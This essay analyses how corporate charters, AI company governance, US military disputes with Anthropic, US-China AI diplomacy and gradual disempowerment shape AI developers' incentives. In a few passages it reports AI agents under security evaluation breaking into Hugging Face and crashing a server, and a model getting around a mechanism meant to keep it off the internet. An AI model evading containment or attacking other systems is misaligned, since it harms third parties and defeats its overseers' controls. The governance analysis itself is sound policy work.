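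Sincere people can also propose rules that favour their own companies. If compulsory testing cost each developer $50 million a year, Anthropic could pay for it with less than a day's revenue at its third-quarter rate, while a start-up with sales of $20 million might have to close. Amodei has proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. That rule is harder to dismiss as self-serving, because Anthropic's models do a growing share of its research and the wait would slow its own work as well as its rivals'. Anthropic has so far agreed to try a 14-day wait.

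## Do company charters protect the public mission from profit?

Company charters mostly allow directors to put a public mission ahead of profit but don't require it. That helps when the people in charge already care about the mission. OpenAI's charter goes further in that its directors may consider only the mission on safety and security. However, outsiders can see very little of how they apply that rule.

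### What directors of a public benefit corporation must do

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

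The law doesn't set a weight for each interest. Directors meet their duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. Owning shares in the company doesn't count as a conflict by itself. Suppose a board can release a model now and earn $2 billion, or test it for three more months and earn $1.5 billion. If the board read the safety tests and discussed them, it would probably be safe from a lawsuit whether it released the model or waited.

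Members of the public can't sue over how directors balance profit against the mission, because directors owe them no duty to do so. Only shareholders can sue, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, 2% was worth $7.6 billion. Now that the company is listed, $2 million is enough, which is about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83, an amount a charity could afford. Going public therefore made such a case much easier to bring, though no easier to win. Most large shareholders still have more to gain from profit than from enforcing the mission.

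A public benefit corporation must also report to its shareholders on its progress at least every two years. But the board chooses the standards for measuring that progress, and the law doesn't require it to publish the report.

A July 2026 ruling by the Delaware Court of Chancery, *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026), shows how much freedom the directors of a public benefit corporation have. When an ordinary Delaware company sells control of itself, its directors generally have to seek the best price. The law firm Cooley (2026) explains that Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook refused to apply that standard to a public benefit corporation because its directors have to balance other interests too. The shareholders lost because they hadn't alleged enough to overcome the protection for informed, disinterested directors. Cook left open whether courts might sometimes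 examine such sales more strictly. The ruling should reassure a board that wants to turn down a rich but careless buyer, but a board that wanted to accept the offer could rely on the same protection.

### From Alphabet to OpenAI

Google DeepMind says its mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, but its owner, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation, a legal form that doesn't oblige directors to weigh that mission against returns. They can still spend heavily on safety if they can argue that it serves shareholders in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess such arguments. The difference from a public benefit corporation matters mainly when a precaution would clearly leave shareholders worse off.

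OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise money, capping investors' returns and keeping the nonprofit in control. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, the for-profit's operating agreement put the charitable mission above everything else.

OpenAI's nonprofit board used its strongest power on 17 November 2023, when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power*, recounts that Altman returned four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman,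 but if the employees had followed through, it would have been in charge of a company with almost no staff.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a new structure that would have left the nonprofit with only the powers of a minority shareholder. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained better terms, and OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, removing the profit cap. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, then held 26% of the new public benefit corporation, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

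The foundation's powers are much larger than its stake. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI includes these terms:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The company needs the foundation's approval to change its mission or sell itself.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
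- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

The attorney general is a party to the agreement, and disputes under it go to a California court. Enforcement therefore doesn't depend on a shareholder suing, which is an advantage over an ordinary public benefit corporation.

The agreement still leaves gaps. For example, the rule about considering only the mission doesn't expressly cover lobbying. Almost all of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher whom the foundation has since appointed to its board and the committee.

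The foundation also gains when the company grows. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring and close to $200 billion by September 2026, so a 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost it about $2 billion it could have spent on medical research or other good causes. Its directors could sincerely want to avoid that loss even if they had none of their own money invested.

Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members work part-time. The group also questions how the company handled the events that led to the Hugging Face attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a security evaluation, but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days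 later, before the attack. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these warning signs at the time.

### Who can outvote whom at Anthropic

Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, added a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested, which sets them apart from a foundation with a $200 billion stake. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, renewable without limit.

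The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The seven founders control the other three seats through a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees don't run the company or set its strategy. Their influence therefore comes mainly from choosing directors.

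The trust could lose its board majority in a serious dispute. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, a committee of the board can reject the trust's choice for one designated seat, or its removal of that director without cause, and the company's employees then vote to decide the matter. In a serious dispute, the trust would fully control three seats, the founders would control three, and the employees could determine who held the seventh. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

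For months in 2026, the trust didn't have the board majority it was entitled to. One of the four directors it had chosen resigned in May, and the seat was still empty in October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally have broken a tie.

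Anthropic's founders can keep a majority of the vote while owning little of the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder has about 240 million shares and that together they own roughly 10% of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the vote.

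The special share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in their joint holding company. The trust's right to elect directors has no end date, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave. However, he thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

However, Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. loops examined the charter in force before the share sale and found no such override. The charter allowed the trust's special share to become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders agreed. loops inferred that any way to overrule the trust was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. If so, the public could not read the terms for removing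 this safeguard, which makes it hard to rely on.

### What changes when the public can buy shares

In many listed companies, investors who want faster growth can vote out the directors. Anthropic's public shareholders can't, because the founders' share carries more votes than all of theirs combined. But if a majority of the founders can't agree how to vote, their share follows the votes of the ordinary shares, and public investors would in effect decide. Amazon and Google would have no say even then, because their stakes of 14.6% and 13.4% carry no general vote.

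Investors without votes can still put pressure on the company. Axios suggested that the company's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to value its shares less. A lower share price makes raising money more expensive and reduces the value of employees' shares. The loss to employees could matter a great deal if they have to vote on the designated director.

Anthropic's contracts may limit it more than its shareholders do. Zinner reports that it has committed roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it to computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, more than four times its third-quarter revenue. The share sale brought in about $117 billion, so Anthropic can pay for now. But it owes this money whether or not it releases a model, and each data centre it reserves makes a long pause more expensive. The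 trust could elect four very cautious directors, but they would still have to pay these bills.

### Does profit always win?

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) examines whether these legal differences affect what the companies do. Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, wrote the study for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. It describes the business structures of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, compares the companies' practices, and considers legal ways to enforce their missions. OpenAI has changed its structure twice, so Lévesque can also compare the company before and after those changes.

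Lévesque concludes that all three companies resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest". They do so because advanced AI requires so much capital that every developer has to satisfy investors, whatever its charter. Anthropic, for instance, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

Three companies in the same market are too few to separate the effect of a charter from the pressures they share. If all three behave similarly, the charters may have no effect, or OpenAI and Anthropic might have behaved worse without theirs. But because of the word "any", one clear exception would refute the conclusion. A company would have to give up a substantial amount of money for its mission, knowing the likely cost and not expecting to earn it back. To show that the charter mattered, it would also have to be a decision that an ordinary corporation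 with the same leaders would not have made.

The best evidence that a charter has changed a decision comes from OpenAI. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. This is the kind of oversight the structure is meant to allow. However, OpenAI hasn't explained which models were delayed, for how long or why. Kolter also said that nobody had pushed back, which could mean that managers respected the committee or that the delays did little harm to the business.

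Anthropic's refusal to allow every lawful use of its models, which led the US government to cut it off, is a stronger example of giving up money. The refusal may have helped Anthropic with recruitment and with other customers, but it was probably not the profitable choice. However, nothing on record shows that the trust or the company's legal form produced the decision, and its leaders might have refused in an ordinary corporation too.

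Other candidates are weaker. Anthropic's six-week training delay came after the study, and its shares rose on the news. OpenAI's directors defied their investors in 2023, but their decision lasted four days. People also dispute the directors' reasons. Fortune mentions reported safety concerns, while an independent review pointed to a breakdown in trust.

Lévesque's conclusion is therefore too strong if it means that companies never put their principles ahead of money. It holds up better as the narrower claim that, on the public record, no charter has yet made one of these companies accept a large, lasting loss its leaders wanted to avoid.

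### Leaving the mission to a few people

If charters mainly protect leaders who want to do the right thing, it matters who those leaders are and who can replace them. Anthropic's founders can refuse a takeover that would make shareholders rich and end the company's safety work. They could also sincerely decide that humanity is safest if Anthropic moves as fast as possible, and shareholders couldn't outvote them. The trust could elect new directors, but it might need the employees' support, and OpenAI's experience suggests that employees may side with the chief executive.

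Giving more power to independent guardians has its own risks. Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker whose independent board kept control of its social mission after Unilever bought it. Seven American states later sold almost $1 billion of pension-fund holdings in a dispute over the brand's politics. One critic complained that the board could do whatever it wanted, however much it hurt Unilever, and that its members were hard to remove. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, so voters can't replace them if they are wrong about what benefits humanity.

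Control could also pass to fewer founders. Together they keep 50.1% of the vote as long as at least three of them remain, and a majority of those remaining decides how to use it. If four founders left, two of the remaining three could decide most matters that come before Anthropic's shareholders.

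## Where do governments' aims match the public's long-run interest?

Governments and the public both want AI that is reliable, hard to steal and unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so their interests match best there. They conflict most over control, because tools that give officials more power over citizens also reduce citizens' autonomy. A government can do things that Anthropic's founders and trustees can't, such as ordering a competitor's model off the market, and in a democracy voters can replace the government. But governments keep much of their military and police work secret, and voters can't punish them for actions they don't know about.

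### Military advantage and growth

An army wants AI that identifies targets correctly, resists hackers and obeys its officers. The public also benefits from the first two. A foreign state that steals a model can remove the safeguards that stop the model from helping to make weapons, so preventing theft serves survival as well as military advantage. According to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), the White House wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. Obedience, which Korinek and Balwit call direct alignment, helps the public only if the officers give orders that the public would accept.

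Economic growth benefits the public as well as the government, since richer countries can afford better hospitals and schools. But GDP measures how much people pay, not whether they are better off. Suppose a companion app keeps a million subscribers at $20 a month by making them feel guilty about leaving. It adds about $240 million a year to GDP, as much as a tutoring app with the same sales, and the government can tax both. A government that looks only at growth is therefore indifferent to much of AI's effect on autonomy and epistemic quality.

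Governments' indifference to the public's long-run interest turns into conflict with it when a protective rule might slow the industry. According to AGORA's summary, *2025 AI Action Plan*, the US government's plan supports safety evaluations and biosecurity but also removes regulations and ties some funding to each state's AI policies. A state legislature might drop a chatbot law that it thinks is worth $30 million a year to its residents because it fears losing $50 million in federal grants.

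A later proposal would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. A single national rulebook would spare small developers from following fifty state ones. But if the state laws end before a federal law replaces them, the public loses protection in the meantime.

### What the Department of War wanted from Anthropic

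The clearest conflict over autonomy in 2026 was between the US government and Anthropic. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the events from the court record. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he met Dario Amodei and gave the company three days to accept the term.

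Anthropic refused on 26 February. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The department relied on a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude technology that threatens national security, such as software in which the supplier has hidden a back door. The law also covers the risk that anyone might "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the department argued that Anthropic posed this risk.

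Its argument was mainly about reliability. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and can change the model's behaviour with each new version. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

The department also pointed to a dispute over the military operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Media reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about Claude's role in the operation. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software.

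A commander has good reason to worry that software planning an evacuation might refuse an instruction halfway through, because people may die as a result, even if the supplier meant well.

Anthropic answered that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". It also argued that the government had misused a security law, skipped the normal process for cancelling contracts, and punished the company for opposing these uses of its AI. In the appeal court, fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic and one supported the department. Those supporting Anthropic included one from employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google and one from former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

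### Two courts, two answers

The government had designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. On 27 August, a federal district court in California ruled for Anthropic on the narrower law. Judge Rita Lin found that the administration had unconstitutionally punished protected speech, and she permanently barred it from enforcing rules meant to cut the company off from the federal government (CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*). She wrote that officials wanted to "make a public example" of Anthropic and had no articulable basis for thinking it would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

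On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeal court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law but read the 2018 law more broadly. It accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions, but held that a supplier can pose a risk under the 2018 law whatever its motives, because the definition depends on what the supplier does. It also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

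Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists manipulation alongside sabotage and malicious functions, so she thought it covered only deliberate subversion and deception, not a supplier openly enforcing the limits in its contract. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own.

The courts differ partly because they judged different actions under different laws. The department's worry about reliability could explain why it excluded Claude from military systems. It is much harder to see how that worry could justify an order to every civilian agency, since civilian offices, such as those that process farm subsidies, don't need Claude to select targets.

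On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026)). The full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

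### Should a company be able to refuse?

A democratic government can argue that elected officials and courts should decide how the country defends itself, and that a private company shouldn't have a veto. Anthropic's limits protect Americans only while its leaders want to keep those limits. The next supplier might refuse to help defend an ally, or have no limits at all.

But "any lawful use" protects people only as well as the law does, and governments wrote many surveillance laws when watching people was expensive. If an officer earning $50 an hour needs an hour to read one person's messages from one day, reading a million people's messages costs $50 million a day. If AI does the job for one cent per person, the total falls to $10,000 a day. Officials who could once afford to use this power only against suspects could then afford to use it on everyone, even if the law stays the same.

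Autonomous weapons weaken another practical limit on governments. A government that orders an attack on its own citizens needs soldiers to carry it out, and some may refuse. Those refusals matter less if the government has weapons that obey every order, and the danger grows as the weapons become more reliable.

The department therefore had a sound reason not to depend on software that might refuse an order, but it could have bought different software. The designation went further and stopped contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Suppose a developer would normally lose a $200 million contract by refusing a term. If a designation would also cost it $1 billion of business with contractors, refusing becomes six times as expensive. Fewer developers will then keep limits that protect the public, including limits that don't affect whether their software is reliable in battle.

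Even if Anthropic won completely, the public would have weak protection, because the department could still buy AI from a company that allows mass surveillance. Only a law that applies to every supplier would prevent that.

### Does AI help rulers stay in power?

The incentive to control citizens can lead governments with few legal limits to buy more surveillance technology. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used data from China on AI firms, government purchases and local unrest since the early 2010s. They found that local authorities bought more facial recognition after unrest.

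Places with unrest may differ from quiet ones in many ways, so the researchers used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but has no obvious connection with police budgets. Unrest linked to the weather was also followed by more purchases, which suggests that the unrest caused them.

The technology then seemed to reduce unrest. Weather that usually favours protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition. A city that buys cameras may also hire more police or tighten censorship, so the cameras may explain only part of the difference. People who protest less don't necessarily have fewer complaints.

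Companies that won government contracts benefited too. They went on to develop more software for both government and commercial customers, and became more likely to export. The government's interest in control and the companies' interest in profit therefore supported each other. A ruler who fears protest pays for better surveillance, and the companies can use what they learn to make products they sell elsewhere.

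A companion paper from the same year, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. It found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States. The purchases from China coincided with weaker institutions, but governments that were already becoming more repressive may have wanted more surveillance.

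Language models could extend this kind of control from faces to what people write. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. Some users had asked ChatGPT for help with plans to monitor social media, and one had asked for help with a proposal to track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, by combining travel and police records. Officials, or people working for them, probably saw a use for the technology, but a request for a proposal doesn't prove that anyone built the system, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that it catches misuse.

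According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that authoritarian governments could use AI to create high-tech surveillance states, and said it was committed to working with free societies to prevent this. Yet Anthropic's own dispute over mass surveillance was with an elected government. Elections, courts and newspapers make abuse harder to hide, but elected leaders can still be tempted to watch their opponents.

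### Why a rival makes more risk acceptable

A government can sincerely want to protect its people from a catastrophe and still join a race that makes one more likely. Suppose it counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100 and a rival's lead in AI as a loss of 40. The table gives invented odds for a country slightly ahead of its rival.

| Choice | Chance of catastrophe | Chance that the rival leads if there is no catastrophe | Expected loss |
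|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 10% | 20% | 17.2 |
| It slows down alone | 6% | 50% | 24.8 |
| Both slow down | 2% | 20% | 9.8 |

Slowing down alone would lower the chance of catastrophe, but the government still prefers to race because it fears the rival would take the lead. It would do best if both countries slowed down. It can therefore consistently want both to beat its rival and to agree on shared limits, much as the companies in the race models can.

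The answer depends on how bad the rival's lead would be. If the government counted it as a loss of only 5, its expected loss would be about 8.4 from slowing down alone and 10.9 from racing, so it would slow down whatever the other country did. Citizens too may have good reason to fear a rival's lead, particularly if the rival is a dictatorship that could end their self-government. But an official may also care about prestige or the next election, and so accept more risk than citizens would want.

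Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, makes a similar argument. He writes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, but he also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The controls can protect an American lead, which might give American developers time to be careful. They also handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and could make Chinese officials suspect that safety talks are another way to hold China back.

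### What China wants, and what the two countries agreed

China states its aims fairly openly. Its 2017 national AI plan set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan presented AI as a source of growth and military strength, and as a way to maintain social stability, partly by detecting changes in what groups of people think and feel. Rules from 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

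The Chinese government's desire for control can coincide with the goal of human survival, because a ruling party that fears losing power also has reason to fear AI that nobody can control. In Washington in September 2026, China's president, Xi Jinping, said that AI must develop under human control. Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). But AI that always obeyed the party could still threaten citizens' autonomy, because human control is not the same as public control.

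After the visit, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. The main difference is that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, said the next round of the dialogue would take place in November.

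US and Chinese economic officials had earlier discussed sharing information about risks and warning each other early, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on communication during military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

An incident channel is useful because an accident can look like an attack. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. If similar agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might assume the US government had sent them. A quick call could clear up what had happened and help engineers stop the agents. Both governments gain from such a channel even if they don't trust each other, and neither has to slow its AI development.

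The arrangement doesn't restrict what either country may build, and a government can keep an embarrassing incident secret. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement and argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. A phone line could slightly lower the chance of catastrophe in every row of the table above, but it would move the countries from the first row to the third only if talking eventually led to limits that each could verify.

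### Early access and withdrawn models

US domestic policy combined protection, rivalry and growth. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

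Thirty days of early access to a model gives experts time to test whether it helps people make biological weapons, and gives software companies time to fix weaknesses it can exploit. Intelligence agencies can also use the access to learn what the model could do to foreign computers. The public would welcome the testing but might have doubts about the agencies' use of the access. It has little chance to judge, because the administration was refusing to release information on the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

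The withdrawal of Anthropic's models shows that a government hostile to regulation can still stop a product quickly. That power could prevent a disaster, but the government that used it was also fighting Anthropic in court. It is also a poor incentive for safety if companies don't know how to avoid having it used against them. A developer that knows it must pass a particular biosecurity test will spend money on passing, but one that suspects the decision depends on its relations with the White House has more reason to spend the money on lobbyists and to keep quiet about surveillance.

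### An accord without penalties

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, asks much less of developers. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

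- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that it doesn't hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

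The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord acknowledges that laws may eventually make sense, but it creates no new legal requirements or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

The accord still has some value. An outside auditor may find a fault that the company's engineers missed, and a board committee that receives the report can't easily claim ignorance later. If every signatory follows the common standards, they could also reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious.

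But the companies already had several of the practices in place, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), and the practices had not always worked. The model behind the Hugging Face attack had got around a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed staff warnings about safety months before the company's models first broke into other organisations' systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). More checks help when managers don't know about a danger, but they do much less when managers know and carry on, because the accord sends the reports to the company's own board and sets no penalty if the board ignores them.

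The signatories disagreed about what the accord meant. Amodei called it only "a start", Basu reports, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them. That preference serves growth and lets the government take credit for safety without being blamed for slowing the industry.

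Trump's later remarks suggest that rivalry with China also limits how much AI regulation he will accept. In early November he said, "I don't mind guardrails," provided that they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). His objection about China would be much weaker if Beijing accepted the same limits and each country could verify the other's compliance, but he would still object to regulation itself, and the companies would still have reasons to encourage that objection.

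## What happens to these incentives if human work is no longer needed?

Governments and companies have always needed people to work, and governments have also needed them to pay taxes and fight wars. That need gives even a selfish ruler or employer some reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI could do nearly all human work better and more cheaply, that reason would mostly disappear. People would still have votes, legal rights and property, but they would have less to bargain with if someone tried to take these away.

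### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't function without people. A coffee chain pays its staff because it needs them, and the wages let them buy coffee. A dictator needs engineers to run the power stations and soldiers who will obey orders. On this account, South Korea and Taiwan invested in education while they were still autocracies, and this helped make them democracies about two generations later.

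The next premise is that AI can remove the need for people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. AI may compete for the new tasks too. Training another surgeon takes many years, but a company can copy a trained model as soon as it has the computing power. Students and employers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which would make people easier to replace.

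Anyone who still requires human approval is then at a competitive disadvantage. If one firm needs a manager to approve every purchase and its rival lets AI buy supplies in seconds, the rival can charge less. The cautious firm has to copy it or lose customers. Armies that wait for human approval face similar pressure.

Technology has previously changed whom rulers need. The Intelligence Curse, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, recounts an example from research by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze weapons were so scarce that only a small elite could get them, and this elite dominated both the battlefield and society. Iron later let rulers arm much of the population, and wealth and power became more evenly spread. AI could have the same effect as bronze if military strength came to depend on a few owners of chips and robots.

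The last premise is that people would find it hard to regain influence once they had lost it. A strike achieves little if nobody needs the strikers, and a government with AI surveillance could stop protests before they grow. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people live comfortably but have little say in what happens, and a worse one, in which they can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Even in the milder outcome, humanity would permanently lose its ability to shape its future.

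All of this could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an experiment in which organisations of AI agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. The experiment doesn't show that the single agents were perfectly aligned, so it only weakly supports the larger claim that well-behaved systems can together produce a harmful society.

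### How one loss leads to another

If AI companies earn a growing share of profits, they can spend more on lobbying for rules that let them replace more workers. They can also pay to influence public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

Culture could change in ways that make this easier. In the past, an idea that ruined the people who believed it tended to die out with their community, but AI systems could keep producing and spreading it even after that. People who already rely on AI for advice and company might also come to see letting it make public decisions as natural, and vote for that. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people would compete with teams of humans and AI before competing with AI alone. If the human members mostly approve what the AI proposes, human values could lose influence even while a person is still in charge of every team.

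Attempts to solve one problem can make another worse. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. Citizens then rely on the government for money, and it no longer depends on their taxes. If the government also regulates AI-made media to protect people from manipulation, it gains more control over what they hear.

These connections can also protect people. Voters who still have power can tax AI companies and use the money to fund schools, courts and independent journalism. Kulveit and colleagues show how people could gradually lose influence in all three areas, but they don't measure whether that tendency is stronger than the protective one.

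### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine use the term "intelligence curse" for what happens when governments and companies get their income from AI and lose their incentive to invest in people. They compare it with the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government that can sell oil has less reason to build schools, because educated citizens add little to its revenue.

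Drago and Laine report that oil provides about 75% of state revenue in Saudi Arabia and 30% in Norway. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average state's revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching for that share to rise towards the oil states' levels. They expect AI to be a worse curse than oil, because oil runs out and oil states still need people to run the rest of the country.

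Research on oil states suggests that their outcomes vary. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats share oil money when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine quote this work but find little comfort in it, because surveillance and armed drones could remove the threat.

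Democracies seem to do better. Masi and Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway, which had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in its national fund. This is encouraging for other established democracies, but Norway still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil and still needs its nurses, teachers and engineers, so its experience doesn't show what happens when a state can do without its people's taxes and work.

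Some researchers doubt that oil causes the damage. Bad government may keep a country from developing other industries, which leaves oil as a large share of its economy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries from as early as 1800 and reported in 2011 that relying on oil and minerals did not make them less democratic over time. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appears only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil income that had mostly gone to foreign companies. If they are right, the danger comes from money that reaches the government without passing through citizens' hands, which is also the main worry about AI.

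### Two states and a strike

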